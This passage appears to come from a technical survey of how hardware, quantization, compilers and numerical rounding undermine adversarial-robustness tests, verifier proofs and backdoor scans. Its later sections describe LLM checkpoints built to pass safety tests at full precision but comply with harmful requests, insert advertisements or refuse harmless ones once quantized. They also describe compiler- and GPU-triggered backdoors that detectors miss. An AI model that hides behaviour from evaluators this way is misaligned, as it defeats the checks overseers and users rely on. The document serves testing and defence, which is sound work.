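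An attacker can deliberately create the rare input that a model classifies differently on different processors. Schlögl and colleagues show a clothing classifier that identified an image as a shirt with a confidence of 0.98742348 on two Intel processors and 0.98742346 on an AMD one. After a search had moved the image to the decision boundary, the Intel machines still classified it as a shirt, with a confidence of 0.50000011, but the AMD machine classified it as a coat, with 0.49999996.

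### Attacks that stop at the boundary

Some standard attacks, including DeepFool, FAB, Carlini-Wagner and the Boundary attack, leave their final images just beyond the decision boundary, so some of these images will return to the correct class on a second device, as they can after quantization. This does not show that the second device is more robust, because a slightly larger change would probably cause a misclassification there too.

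One remedy is to require a margin. The Carlini-Wagner attack has a setting for this, κ, in the part of its loss that measures success:

max(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i, −κ)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class. With κ = 0, the attack stops raising the wrong class's score once the two scores are equal. With κ above 2h, it continues until the wrong class leads by enough to stay ahead after the move. The final change must still be within the perturbation budget. PGD needs this setting less because it keeps raising the loss for as long as the budget allows. In the brain-signal experiment, for example, the Jetson computer gave the same prediction as the simulation on 95–98% of PGD inputs.

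To estimate h, the tester can run several hundred clean and adversarial inputs on both devices and take the largest difference in scores. Other inputs may produce a larger difference, so κ should be a few times larger than 2h. If the device returns only labels, the tester cannot measure h and has to attack that device directly.

Adversarial inputs found with a margin on the first device also fool the second, but the attack can miss inputs that fool only the second device. The first device classifies those inputs correctly by less than 2h. Suppose an attack leaves 440 of 1,000 images correctly classified, and the smallest margin it found is below 2h on three of them. Robust accuracy on the second device could then be as low as 43.7%, assuming the attack was strong enough. With 32-bit arithmetic, very few images will usually fall below 2h, and one attack with a margin may be enough for many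 devices. In BF16, or when rounded activations have enlarged the differences between devices, there may be enough such images to justify a new attack on each device.

### Disagreements between linear-algebra libraries

Frameworks like PyTorch pass most of their matrix arithmetic to a separate library, such as Intel MKL, OpenBLAS, Apple Accelerate or NVIDIA cuBLAS. These libraries follow the BLAS specification, which defines the inputs and outputs of each operation but not the order of the steps. Each library divides the matrices into blocks that suit the chip's memory, then adds up the results in its own order.

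Möller, Pirch and colleagues (*Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, 2025) searched for images that the same model labels differently depending on which linear algebra library runs it. They used 32-bit arithmetic and accepted only valid 8-bit images, which made the search harder because such images cannot hold arbitrarily small changes. On a small network for the Fashion-MNIST clothing dataset, the search succeeded 16–24% of the time, depending on the pair of libraries. On a CIFAR-10 network, it succeeded 9–16% of the time when OpenBLAS was paired with the other CPU libraries and 95% of the time when it was paired with cuBLAS, a GPU library.

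These percentages do not measure how much robustness a model loses when the library changes. The search keeps pixel values within the valid range but does not limit the distance from the original image, so it can reach a decision boundary even in an adversarially trained classifier, whose boundaries are further from most images. To measure a transfer gap, the tester would have to run the search within the defence's perturbation budget and count the images that the reference library classifies correctly but the deployed library does not.

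The results show that a library is part of the deployed configuration, even when the processor stays the same. Möller and colleagues also propose a defence, which BIFOLD, their research institute in Berlin, describes as tiny noise derived from a secret key. The noise is too small to affect ordinary predictions but makes differences between libraries harder to exploit. Konrad Rieck, one of the researchers, says it makes the attacks significantly harder without eliminating the underlying weakness. A white-box test of this defence should give the attacker the key, and a separate test can measure how much protection comes from keeping the key secret.

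### Accumulation order on a shared GPU

Some GPU operations let many threads add to the same total, each as soon as it finishes. The order of the additions therefore changes from run to run, and other programs on the GPU can influence it. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, asked whether an attacker could use this to change a prediction without altering the input.

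The researchers began with a linear classifier and an input exactly on its boundary, where the correct total was zero. Over all the orders of addition they considered, the computed total varied by about 3 × 10⁻⁹ in either direction, but by only 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ in 1,000 ordinary runs. Repeating a test on an idle machine therefore covered less than a third of the possible range. By running matrix multiplications of a carefully chosen size on the same GPU, they could push inputs near the boundary into the class they wanted at least 82.7% of the time. Inputs far enough from the boundary never changed class, as the margin condition predicts.

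Their larger experiment used a ten-layer graph neural network, which classifies items in a network by combining information from their neighbours. The items were scientific papers linked by citations. The table shows how many of 500 papers the 100 trained models classified correctly on average.

| Input attack and budget | Fixed order | 10,000 ordinary runs | Chosen background work | Worst order found |
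|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 405 | 405 | 403 | 402 |
| FGSM, 0.01 | 369 | 369 | 369 | 369 |
| PGD, 0.01 | 326 | 326 | 313 | 309 |
| Targeted, 0.001 | 331 | 331 | 327 | 326 |
| Targeted, 0.01 | 316 | 316 | 303 | 298 |

The targeted attack moves inputs towards the decision boundary, where they are most vulnerable to a change of order. In the third column, a paper counts as wrong if any of the 10,000 runs misclassified it, yet the results match those for a fixed order. In the fourth, a paper counts as wrong if the background work changed its label in at least 75% of 1,000 runs. Raising that threshold to 85% made the attack ineffective.

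Shanmugavelu and colleagues report that adversarial accuracy fell by up to 4.6%, with the largest drop under the targeted attack at 0.01. The averages in their table show a smaller drop, from 316 correctly classified papers to 303, which is 2.6 percentage points, or 4.1% of the original 316. The standard deviation between trained models was 9 to 21 papers, so the drop could be hard to see in one model, although an average over 100 models is much more precise.

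The last column comes from an optimization that searches for a harmful accumulation order. It assumes that any order can occur, so accuracy on a real GPU may never fall that low. The figure is also not a proven limit, because the optimizer may have missed a worse order. Still, the search takes less compute than running the model thousands of times under different conditions, and a tester can use it to decide whether to investigate accumulation order further.

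The usual threat model does not cover this attack, because the attacker has to run programs on the victim's GPU. That is implausible for a camera chip but possible on a cloud GPU that several customers share. Shanmugavelu and colleagues found that background work and dividing a GPU into virtual partitions both affected the order of additions, but limiting its power did not. For a cloud deployment, the tester should therefore repeat the final test under realistic load and with the partitioning used in deployment.

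### Medical models served on several GPUs

Large models often run on several GPUs at once. Each GPU computes part of a sum, which again changes the order of additions. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared medical models on one device with the same models split over two or four GPUs. The single-device reference used HuggingFace's standard software, while the deployed versions used DeepSpeed, FSDP, vLLM and TensorRT-LLM.

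Wang and colleagues first tested a 7-billion-parameter medical language model on questions with no attack. Its outputs under DeepSpeed differed from those of the reference system for 24.9% of 14,369 US medical questions, 25.8% of 34,253 Chinese ones and 45.8% of 16,407 questions from a third set. These rates are surprisingly high for a change that does not alter the weights. They do not report how often the reference system's own outputs differed between two runs, so random sampling or unstable kernels could account for some of the differences.

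Answer length may matter too, because a single changed token can alter everything after it. If the chance of a change is 0.1% per token, 26% of 300-token answers will differ somewhere. Many of those answers may still give the same medical advice. A better test would compare the final diagnosis or option chosen, and run each system twice to measure how much its answers vary between runs.

Wang and colleagues then searched for altered images that the reference system still classified correctly but the deployed one got wrong, changing each pixel value by at most 0.03 (about 8/255). They also tried to repair the mismatch by identifying the layers where the difference between the two systems grew most sharply and running only those layers in higher precision. The table gives the percentage of images for which the search succeeded on two GPUs, before and after the repair.

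| Model | DeepSpeed | FSDP | vLLM | TensorRT-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 27 → 0 | 22 → 0 | – | – |
| RCLIP | 41 → 1 | 38 → 0 | – | – |
| BLIP2-OPT-2.7B | 51 → 19 | 47 → 30 | 98 → 45 | 96 → 7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33 → 13 | 42 → 4 | 93 → 86 | 47 → 46 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33 → 24 | 65 → 38 | 81 → 17 | 81 → 1 |

The first two models take only images as input, while the other three also take text. Using four GPUs instead of two had little effect on the results. On average the repair reduced the success rate from 56% to 21%, but it barely helped Qwen2.5-VL on vLLM or TensorRT-LLM. Anyone who adopts the repair should run a new search afterwards, because it moves the boundary and the old images may no longer lie on it.

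As with the linear-algebra libraries, these rates measure disagreement between systems rather than robustness. An image that fools both systems counts as a failure of the search, so the rate could be zero even for a model with no robustness. For a defended model, it is more useful to compare robust accuracy under separate attacks on each system and to count the images that only the deployed system gets wrong.

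The differences between frameworks also suggest that the order of additions is not the only cause. Qwen2.5-VL had a rate of 33% on DeepSpeed and 93% on vLLM. Wang and colleagues kept the checkpoint, image and prompt the same, but frameworks can differ in number format, in how they implement a layer and sometimes in how they prepare an image. Most of the silent errors that Gu and colleagues studied in serving engines also had causes other than rounding. When two systems disagree this often, a tester should look for a bug or a configuration error before attributing the difference to rounding.

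### Deterministic and batch-invariant inference

Schlögl and colleagues call inference deterministic if the same model and input always give the same output on one platform, and consistent if they give the same output on every platform. Inference on the CPUs they tested was deterministic but not consistent. A developer who switches on a framework's deterministic mode can repeat a test exactly, but has no guarantee that the result applies to another chip.

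To get deterministic inference on a GPU, the developer has to fix the convolution algorithms instead of letting auto-tuning choose them, and replace operations that add results in order of arrival. Shanmugavelu and colleagues rewrote part of a graph-network library for their fixed-order comparison, and they are unsure whether a complete rewrite could keep the library's full functionality and speed.

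Batch size is a separate problem because a library may split a long sum one way for a single request and another way for 64, to keep the GPU busy in each case. On a public server, the batch depends on how many other people are using the service, so the same prompt can produce different answers even if every kernel is deterministic for a fixed batch. Batch-invariant kernels solve this by splitting each sum the same way regardless of batch size, but they are usually slower.

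A tester can check whether batching changes a model's outputs by sending one prompt alone, then in batches with various other prompts, and comparing the output scores. If the service cannot use batch-invariant kernels, the security test should cover the batch sizes the service will use, because a test that sends one request at a time would miss a jailbreak that works only in large batches.

The easiest way to get exact agreement is to keep the original machine. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) examine the same problem in audits that recompute a model's training. They accept that an auditor can demand zero error when the original hardware and software are available, but consider this unrealistic as a general rule. It is also unrealistic for a phone app that must run on hundreds of different chips.

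Higher precision reduces h but does not make devices agree exactly. It may be enough to handle small accidental differences, but not to stop someone who can alter the weights before deployment. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* reports that such an attacker can make a chosen prediction depend on the GPU even in 32-bit arithmetic.

Determinism makes results easier to reproduce, and it stops an attacker from succeeding by resubmitting the same input until variation in the arithmetic produces the result they want. But an attacker with an identical machine can also be sure that an input which works there will work on the target, so determinism is not a defence in itself.

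### IBM's analog chip

Some hardware gives results that vary so much that its designers present the variation as a defence against adversarial attacks. One example is analog in-memory computing, which stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny device. Voltages represent the inputs, and the resulting currents add up in the wires, so the chip multiplies and sums without moving the weights out of memory. This saves energy but makes every calculation slightly inexact.

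In *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024) tested an IBM research chip that stores weights as conductances in phase-change memory, where conductance depends on the physical state of the material. The conductance written for a weight never matches its target exactly, and this fixed error is called programming noise. Each read adds new noise, as do the circuits that measure the output. The researchers prepared a CIFAR-10 network for the chip by adding noise to its weights during training, then compared five platforms.

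| Platform | Clean accuracy (%) | Where they made the adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, 32-bit | 88.42 | Same platform |
| Network retrained with noise, 32-bit | 87.80 | Same platform |
| Simulated digital chip, 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations | 86.56 | Same platform |
| Software model of the analog chip | 84.85 | Same platform |
| Analog chip | 84.31 | Software model of the chip |

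The attacks were PGD, Square Attack and OnePixel, which changes only a few pixels. Lammie and colleagues measured attack success as a share of the images that each platform had classified correctly before the attack. The original network was easiest to attack. Retraining with noise helped a little, the digital chip did better, and the analog chip resisted all three attacks best. They conclude that the analog chip's noise is an effective defence at no extra hardware cost.

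The last row of the table weakens that conclusion. For every other platform, the attack ran on the system under test, but the researchers tested the chip with inputs they had made by attacking a software model of it. Some of the chip's apparent robustness could therefore come from attacks that transferred imperfectly from the model. The chip and the model gave similar results, which suggests that the transfer loss was not large, but this does not show whether the attack on the noisy model was strong enough.

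Lammie and colleagues also ran hardware-in-the-loop attacks, which use the chip itself to generate the inputs. To get gradients for PGD, they needed to know the weights that the chip had actually stored. They estimated these from 2,000 multiplications on each of the chip's memory arrays, choosing the weights Ĝ that best explained the measured outputs:

Ĝ = argmin over G of Σ_b ‖G·x_b − ỹ_b‖

Here x_b is a known input to the array and ỹ_b is the noisy output. They then ran each image through the chip, calculated gradients in software with the estimated weights, changed the image and repeated. The process was slow, so they used 1,000 test images. These attacks fooled the chip more often than inputs made on the software model did, so the main results had overstated the chip's robustness. The chip still resisted these stronger attacks better than the simulated digital chip resisted attacks made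 against it.

Whether that remaining advantage is real depends partly on how the attacker handled the noise. As described in the paper, each attack step uses only one noisy pass through the chip. Suppose the true gradient for a pixel is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. One pass gives the correct sign, which is all that PGD uses, 63% of the time. Averaging 100 passes reduces the standard deviation to 0.3 and gives the correct sign more than 99.9% of the time. Croce and Hein used the same kind of averaging to lower the measured robustness of other randomized defences.

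Square Attack and OnePixel do not use gradients, but they compare the model's scores before and after a change to the input. Noise can hide whether the change helped. An attacker can also average the scores, but this requires more queries.

In simulations, Lammie and colleagues adjusted different kinds of noise until each lowered clean accuracy by 5%, then compared how well each protected the network from attacks. Noise added to the outputs protected it more than noise in the weights. Drawing the noise once or redrawing it for every batch made almost no difference. That last result is another reason for caution, because noise that stays fixed after programming only gives the network different weights. An attacker who attacks those exact weights faces an ordinary deterministic network and has no randomness to average out.

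The simulation may have drawn new programming noise between making the inputs and testing them, in which case the result would show how poorly attacks carry over from one copy of the chip to another. The attacks may also have been too weak to separate the two cases. A tester could settle this by fixing the programming noise, attacking the resulting weights directly with many steps and restarts, and testing on those same weights.

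In the main experiment by Lammie and colleagues, adversarial inputs made with a general software model worked about as well on the real chip as on the model, so an attacker may not need access to each device. This is evidence against their argument that inputs made on one chip are specific to it and so are not useful for attacking many devices at once.

The chip also changes over time because its conductances drift. In simulation, clean accuracy fell from 87.1% just after programming to 83.7% after a day and 80.9% after a week, while resistance to the attacks tended to increase. A test report should therefore state the time between programming and testing. Lammie and colleagues expect the protection to shrink as engineers reduce the noise, because less noise improves accuracy but makes attacks easier. In their simulations, weight noise mild enough to have lowered accuracy by only 1% or 2.5%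 gave much less protection than the chip did.

None of this shows how an adversarially trained network would behave on the chip. Programming noise might push some of its thin margins below zero, as coarse rounding can. A useful experiment would compare a defended and an undefended network on both the analog chip and a digital one, at a standard budget such as 8/255, with gradients averaged over repeated passes. Lammie and colleagues instead varied the number of attack steps and the budget together, and set the upper limits by checking when people could no longer recognize the original class, so their success rates are not comparable with published robust accuracies.

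### Approximate arithmetic

Approximate computing saves energy by using multipliers that skip part of the exact calculation. The argument for using it as a defence is that adversarial inputs made with exact arithmetic may fail on the approximate chip. Quantization looked like a defence on the same evidence, which is weak in both cases because it tests only whether attacks transfer.

An approximate digital multiplier is also easier to model than an analog chip, because it normally makes the same error every time it multiplies the same two numbers. An 8-bit multiplier has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so a table can list every result. An attacker with that table can calculate the model's exact output on that hardware and use ordinary multiplication to approximate the gradient, much as the straight-through estimator approximates the gradient of rounding. Lammie and colleagues similarly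 point out that an attacker can predict a digital accelerator's errors while generating adversarial inputs. In their simulations of the analog chip, the predictable errors alone added only a little robustness.

Testing a claim that approximate multipliers make a network more robust requires the same sequence of attacks used on a quantized model, with a simulation that includes the multipliers' errors. The control is the same network, with similar clean accuracy, on a chip with exact multipliers. If new attacks made for each chip succeed equally often, the approximate arithmetic has only stopped older adversarial inputs from working.

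## Proofs and backdoor scans done before deployment

An attack can show that a defence fails but not that it holds. Some developers therefore offer stronger evidence with a model, either a mathematical proof that no allowed perturbation changes a prediction or a scan that found no backdoor. They usually produce this evidence on the full-precision checkpoint in a research framework. The user then quantizes the model, compiles it or moves it to another chip, which produces a function that the proof or scan did not cover.

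Differences between the form of a model that people check and the form they run matter more when the developer is hostile. With an honest developer, most of these differences are small and accidental, but a hostile developer can choose weights that behave well in the form people check and badly in the form they run.

### What a verifier proves

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that every input within a perturbation budget gets the same label. It returns true, false or unknown. A sound verifier never returns true when the property is false, and a complete one returns true whenever the property holds. Soundness matters more for security, because an "unknown" only leaves the model without a guarantee, while a wrong "true" gives it a false one.

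The simplest method is interval bound propagation. Suppose a model has two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, and the correct class outscores the other by 2x₁ − x₂. If an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4. The lead is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and at most 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0. Since it is always positive, no allowed perturbation can change the label. In a network, the verifier computes such intervals layer by layer.

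The verifier's own arithmetic also rounds, so a careful verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The final interval then contains the exact real-number result, but the user's device does not compute that exact result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier theoretically sound if it correctly bounds the ideal real-valued output, and practically sound only if it bounds every output that the deployed system can produce.

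A verifier can be theoretically sound and still miss a device's output if the two add numbers in different orders. For example, the 64-bit floating-point format can store 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2, but not the odd number between them. A device that computes 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right outputs 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. A verifier that computes 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 makes no rounding error and returns the interval [1, 1], which contains the exact answer but not the device's output. A verifier that follows the device's order has to widen 2⁵³ + 1 to the interval from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 2, so it returns [0, 2], which contains both 0 and 1.

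Szász and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Interval bounds always contain the exact value, but if a device may add in any order, the bounds exclude an output the device can produce for some input and some order chosen by the verifier. The lower bound does hold for the device if the verifier adds in the order that gives the smallest output. However, adding the largest numbers first does not reliably find that order, and the researchers suspect that finding it is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is likely to exist. More refined methods that carry formulas through the network have the same flaw, because on a plain sum they reduce to interval arithmetic or something close to it.

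A verifier could avoid the search by allowing for every order at once. Numerical analysts have a standard bound on the error of a sum of n numbers, which holds for any order:

error ≤ (n − 1) · u · Σ|xᵢ| (approximately)

Here u is the largest relative error of one rounding, 2⁻⁵³ in 64-bit arithmetic and 2⁻²⁴ in 32-bit. For the sum above, the bound is about 4, so the verifier would report roughly [−3, 5], which is correct but too wide to prove anything. For an ordinary 32-bit layer that adds 1,000 products with an average size of 0.1, the bound is about 0.006, which a large margin could absorb. But later layers can enlarge the error, and the formula does not cover faster convolution algorithms that transform the numbers before adding them.

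### Proofs that real software contradicts

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for counterexamples to a verifier's proofs. They trained small MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers with PGD adversarial training and checked them with MIPVerify, a verifier designed to be complete. It proved robustness for 94.63% of MNIST images at a budget of 0.1 and 44.73% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255. They then ran the networks in PyTorch with five convolution routines, on a CPU and a GPU.

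The test used 32 proved images from each of two datasets, darkened until the proof only just held. Running them with five convolution routines gave 320 cases. In 82 of these, a search found an image within the perturbation budget that PyTorch classified differently, although MIPVerify had proved that no such image existed. CIFAR-10 accounted for 66 of the 82. Winograd convolution, the least exact routine, failed in 32 of its 64 cases. In 18 cases, PyTorch misclassified the worst image that MIPVerify had identified, so no further search was needed.

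The darkened images had almost no margin left, and most natural images with a proof probably have more, so these results do not mean that a quarter of proofs are false. The threat is greatest when an attacker can choose the whole image rather than only make a small change to someone else's.

CROWN, a looser, incomplete verifier, did better on the same images. It proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones, so its looser bounds acted as a safety margin. That margin disappeared when Jia and Rinard designed the network themselves, and CROWN returned a proof that all five routines contradicted. They also reject the idea of proving a budget of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because someone who controls the weights can make the numerical errors as large as necessary. If the weights come from a trusted source, a spare margin still makes an accidental failure less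 likely, but it does not rule one out.

Szász and colleagues tested whether verifiers detect a network built to exploit its environment. They started with an MNIST classifier and added small sums like the one above, whose results depend on precision or on the order of addition. Depending on the result, the network either has 98.11% accuracy or changes its predictions and has 0.11%. They ran the networks in eight environments, combining two software libraries, a CPU or GPU, and batches of one or ten. They also gave the networks to eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations.

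| What flips the switch | Environments where it flipped | Verifier configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A precision other than the verifier's | As designed, at 32 or 64 bits | 10 of 10 |
| Many orders of addition | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Orders that verifiers cover less often | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Very few orders | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

The precision result is the most worrying in practice, because people often verify in 64-bit arithmetic and deploy in 32-bit. The last row is more hypothetical, since no tested environment used an order that flipped the switch. Batch size alone could determine the outcome. In PyTorch on a GPU, one network had 0.11% accuracy on single images and 98.11% on batches of ten, so a developer who tested in batches would have missed the failure.

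All these networks were deliberately constructed, so they provide little evidence of how often proofs fail for honestly trained networks. They do show that a proof cannot establish that weights from an untrusted source are safe. Quantization is a much larger change than any in the table, so a proof for the full-precision model gives no guarantee for the INT8 one.

### Randomized smoothing in finite precision

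Randomized smoothing gets a guarantee by sampling. The system adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If the true share of copies with that label is at least p, no change smaller than R in ℓ2 distance can alter the result:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.58.

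The proof works for any classifier, including a quantized one with no useful gradients, but p must be measured on the deployed classifier. If quantization lowers p from 0.99 to 0.90, the radius shrinks from 0.58 to 0.32. A tester therefore cannot reuse old certificates for the INT8 model, but can make new ones by sampling that model on the device.

Floating-point noise causes a subtler fault. The proof assumes that a classifier cannot reliably tell noisy copies of two similar images apart. Suppose the computer draws noise only in multiples of 0.01. The third decimal place is then 0 in every noisy copy of a pixel at 0.500 and 3 in every copy of a pixel at 0.503. A classifier that reads this digit can tell the copies apart every time, so the certificate is false. Real floating-point noise leaves much fainter traces of the original value. An ordinary classifier is unlikely to use them, but an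 attacker could build one that does.

Putting the image and the noise on the same grid fixes this. An 8-bit image already uses whole numbers from 0 to 255. If the system draws Gaussian noise, rounds it to whole numbers and adds it in integer arithmetic, the last digit carries no extra information. Adding rounded noise to a whole number gives the same result as adding exact noise and then rounding, so the original formula still holds for 8-bit images. The sampler must produce each whole number with the correct probability, and the program should round R down.

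This repair adds very little computation, but the sampling requires a lot. A tester can only estimate p, so they have to use a lower confidence limit. At 99.9% confidence and σ = 0.25, even a unanimous vote supports a radius of only 0.62 with 1,000 copies, or 0.95 with 100,000. On a microcontroller that takes a tenth of a second per image, 100,000 passes would take nearly three hours.

### Proving the integer model

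The most direct way to address these problems is to verify the arithmetic the device performs. This is easiest for an integer model, where the order of addition doesn't matter unless a total overflows. A 32-bit total cannot overflow if a layer adds fewer than about 65,000 products of 8-bit numbers. The verifier still has to copy the device's rounding rule and handle any floating-point layers.

Jia and Rinard describe a way to get the same benefit on floating-point hardware. If all activations are multiples of 0.1 and all weights are multiples of 0.01, every exact sum is a multiple of 0.001. As long as the floating-point error stays below 0.0005, rounding each sum to the nearest 0.001 removes it. Binary networks restrict weights and activations further, to two values each, and researchers have built verifiers for them that are both sound and complete. But binarization lowers accuracy. The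 fully binary ResNet-18 that Gupta and Ajanthan tested was about 7 points less accurate on clean images than the full-precision one.

Exact verification is also slow. The general problem is NP-complete for the networks that most verifiers handle, and Jia and Rinard tested only 32 images per dataset because MIPVerify took so long on a network with four layers. Rounded activations can make the search harder, because the verifier has to consider each level that an activation might round to. A developer may therefore be able to verify a small sensor model but not a large image classifier.

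Someone who needs floating point can instead fix the runtime. According to Szász and colleagues, interval bounds become practically sound if the device is deterministic and the verifier follows its exact order, precision and rounding. Matching the device this closely requires details that a chip vendor may not publish, and a compiler update can invalidate the proof. Fixing the runtime also rules out auto-tuning, which may slow the model down, though neither paper measures by how much. Szász and colleagues do not offer a practically sound verifier. Using a solver with exact fractions would not be enough, because its proofs apply only to a device that also computes exactly.

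### Five backdoor scans after quantization

Like a proof, a backdoor scan's result may not hold for the deployed model if the scan was run on a different one. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye report that INT8 quantization reduced the detection rate of five scans from 20% to 0%, while the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time.

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and another on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. Both contained a BadNet backdoor, in which a white square of 3 × 3 pixels in the corner makes the model choose class 0. The scans look for different traces:

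- Neural Cleanse searches, for each class, for the smallest patch that sends every image to that class. It raises an alarm if one class needs an unusually small patch.
- Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures look for a separate group of poisoned examples in the network's internal activations.
- STRIP blends an input with other images and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously stable.
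- Fine-Pruning, used here as a detector, looks for neurons that clean images rarely activate.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Backdoor success (%) | Neural Cleanse | Other four scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, full precision | 90.8 | 99.8 | Detected | All missed |
| CIFAR-10, INT8 | 90.8 | 99.8 | Missed | All missed |
| CIFAR-10, simulated INT4 | 52.7 | 91.0 | Missed | All missed |
| GTSRB, full precision | 96.0 | 99.4 | Detected | All missed |
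| GTSRB, INT8 | 96.0 | 99.4 | Missed | All missed |
| GTSRB, simulated INT4 | 95.6 | 99.3 | Detected | All missed |

The 20% is two detections in ten tests, both by Neural Cleanse. The other four scans had already failed at full precision, so the experiment cannot show whether quantization harms them, and the headline result depends on one scan and two backdoored models. Pandey and Ye used standard settings from the original papers and acknowledge that tuning might have helped. They tested only one type of attack and one architecture, and report no false-alarm rates on clean models.

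The Neural Cleanse failure may also come from the software used to run the test. On the full-precision CIFAR-10 model, the patch for class 0 had a size of 215.6, far enough below the median of 282.1 across all classes to raise the alarm. On the INT8 model, the size was 27.9 for every class. Pandey and Ye attribute this to flat regions and jumps that quantization creates in the loss. But if those patches really worked, all ten classes would have become equally easy to reach, with patches about a tenth of the earlier size, even though the model's accuracy had not changed.

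Missing gradients explain the result better. Neural Cleanse minimizes a classification loss plus a penalty on patch size. If the quantized layers pass back no gradient, only the penalty changes the patch, and the search returns the same result for every class. PyTorch's dynamic quantization, which Pandey and Ye used, is meant for running models, not training them. By default it converts linear layers but not convolutions, and a ResNet-18 has only one linear layer. If they kept the default, the "INT8" model was almost entirely in floating point, which would explain why its accuracy and backdoor success were identical to the original's.

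The INT4 results fit this explanation. The INT4 simulation computed in floating point, so gradients could pass through it. Neural Cleanse found the GTSRB backdoor despite the much coarser weights, and failed only on the CIFAR-10 model, which 4-bit rounding had badly damaged. A tester could settle the question by applying the INT8 patches to images and counting how many change class. If few do, the search failed, and the tester should repeat it using the straight-through estimator on a simulation that matches the INT8 file.

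Pandey and Ye recommend scanning before quantization, when the tools work best. This is good advice for an ordinary backdoor like theirs, which is present in both the original and quantized models. But scanning the original model misses harmful behaviour that appears only after quantization.

### Models that misbehave only once quantized

Rounding discards information, so many different full-precision models become the same quantized model. For instance, with a step of 0.01, weights of 0.117 and 0.123 both become 0.12. A quantized model therefore need not behave like the checkpoint it came from. An attacker can publish a checkpoint that passes every test but becomes harmful when users quantize it.

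In *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared ACL, their own method for making such checkpoints, with two earlier methods, ELQ and Q-Misalign. The table shows how often Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct appeared to comply with 520 harmful requests from AdvBench.

| Compliance (%) | FP32 | BF16 | INT8 | FP4 | NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.27 | 3.08 | 4.81 | 4.04 | 2.69 |
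| ELQ | 5.38 | 5.00 | 82.12 | 85.38 | 88.85 |
| Q-Misalign | 2.12 | 3.08 | 74.04 | 78.27 | 77.31 |
| ACL | 2.50 | 2.12 | 94.62 | 93.85 | 96.15 |

The original model hardly changed when quantized, so ordinary rounding damage cannot explain the jump in compliance. The researchers counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as compliance, which can overstate harm. However, the quantized ACL model had not become incoherent, since it still scored 58.30% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, compared with 62.21% for the quantized original. Judging errors are also unlikely to account for a difference of 90 points.

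General benchmarks would not reveal the attack either. At full precision, the ACL checkpoint scored 59.43% on MMLU, close to the 59.74% that the harmless original scored in FP4. Song and colleagues also made one model that inserted advertisements and another that refused harmless requests. Neither did so at full precision, but in INT8 the first inserted advertisements in 69.53% of answers and the second refused in 70.00%.

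The attack works with converters that round each weight by a fixed rule. Song and colleagues leave open whether it also works with converters that optimize the rounding, although they cite a 2025 attack on GGUF, a popular format of that kind. They tested no countermeasure. Switching between INT8, FP4 and NF4 would not have helped, because they designed each checkpoint to misbehave in all three.

### Backdoors released by a compiler or a chip

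A compiler can have a similar effect without changing the number format. It turns a model into faster code, for instance by merging neighbouring operations, and this slightly changes the rounding. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) first measured the effect on ordinary models using three unmodified compilers. Outputs changed by less than about 0.000001, and 100 random test images kept their labels in every case. A developer who ran this check would conclude that compilation was harmless.

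They then built image classifiers in which these tiny differences switch on a backdoor. They tested six models with three compilers on a CPU and a GPU. Before compilation, the models put images with the trigger in the attacker's class about as often as expected by chance. Neural Cleanse, STRIP and two other detectors gave these models scores similar to those of clean ones. After compilation, the trigger worked on 97–100% of images, while at least 99.9% of clean images kept their labels.

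One version of the backdoor targeted PyTorch's compiler on a GPU. Its trigger worked 99.79% of the time there, but only at the chance rate of about 10.8% with the same compiler on a CPU or with either of the other compilers. Scanning a copy compiled for a laptop's CPU could therefore miss the backdoor in the production version.

Chen and colleagues also searched 100 popular models from Hugging Face and report "natural triggers" in 31. They looked for images on which two classes were almost tied, so that the compiler's rounding changed the label, then kept the parts of the image needed to make this happen at least 80% of the time. The finding is weaker than it sounds, partly because those parts can be large. In one example, the search discarded only 25,373 pixels, about half of a standard 224 × 224 image. Also, no one had hidden a behaviour in these models, and the triggers are more like inputs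 on which two linear-algebra libraries give different results.

In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller and colleagues altered models so that a chosen image gets different labels on different GPUs. They tested three ImageNet classifiers on five NVIDIA configurations, with 100 attempts for each pair of configurations. They report success rates above 94% for every pair except one, an A100 and a partition of the same chip, which gave bit-identical results for ResNet-18. The 94% seems to be an average over each GPU's pairings, and the reported spread implies that some pairs fell below 94% for one of the models. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

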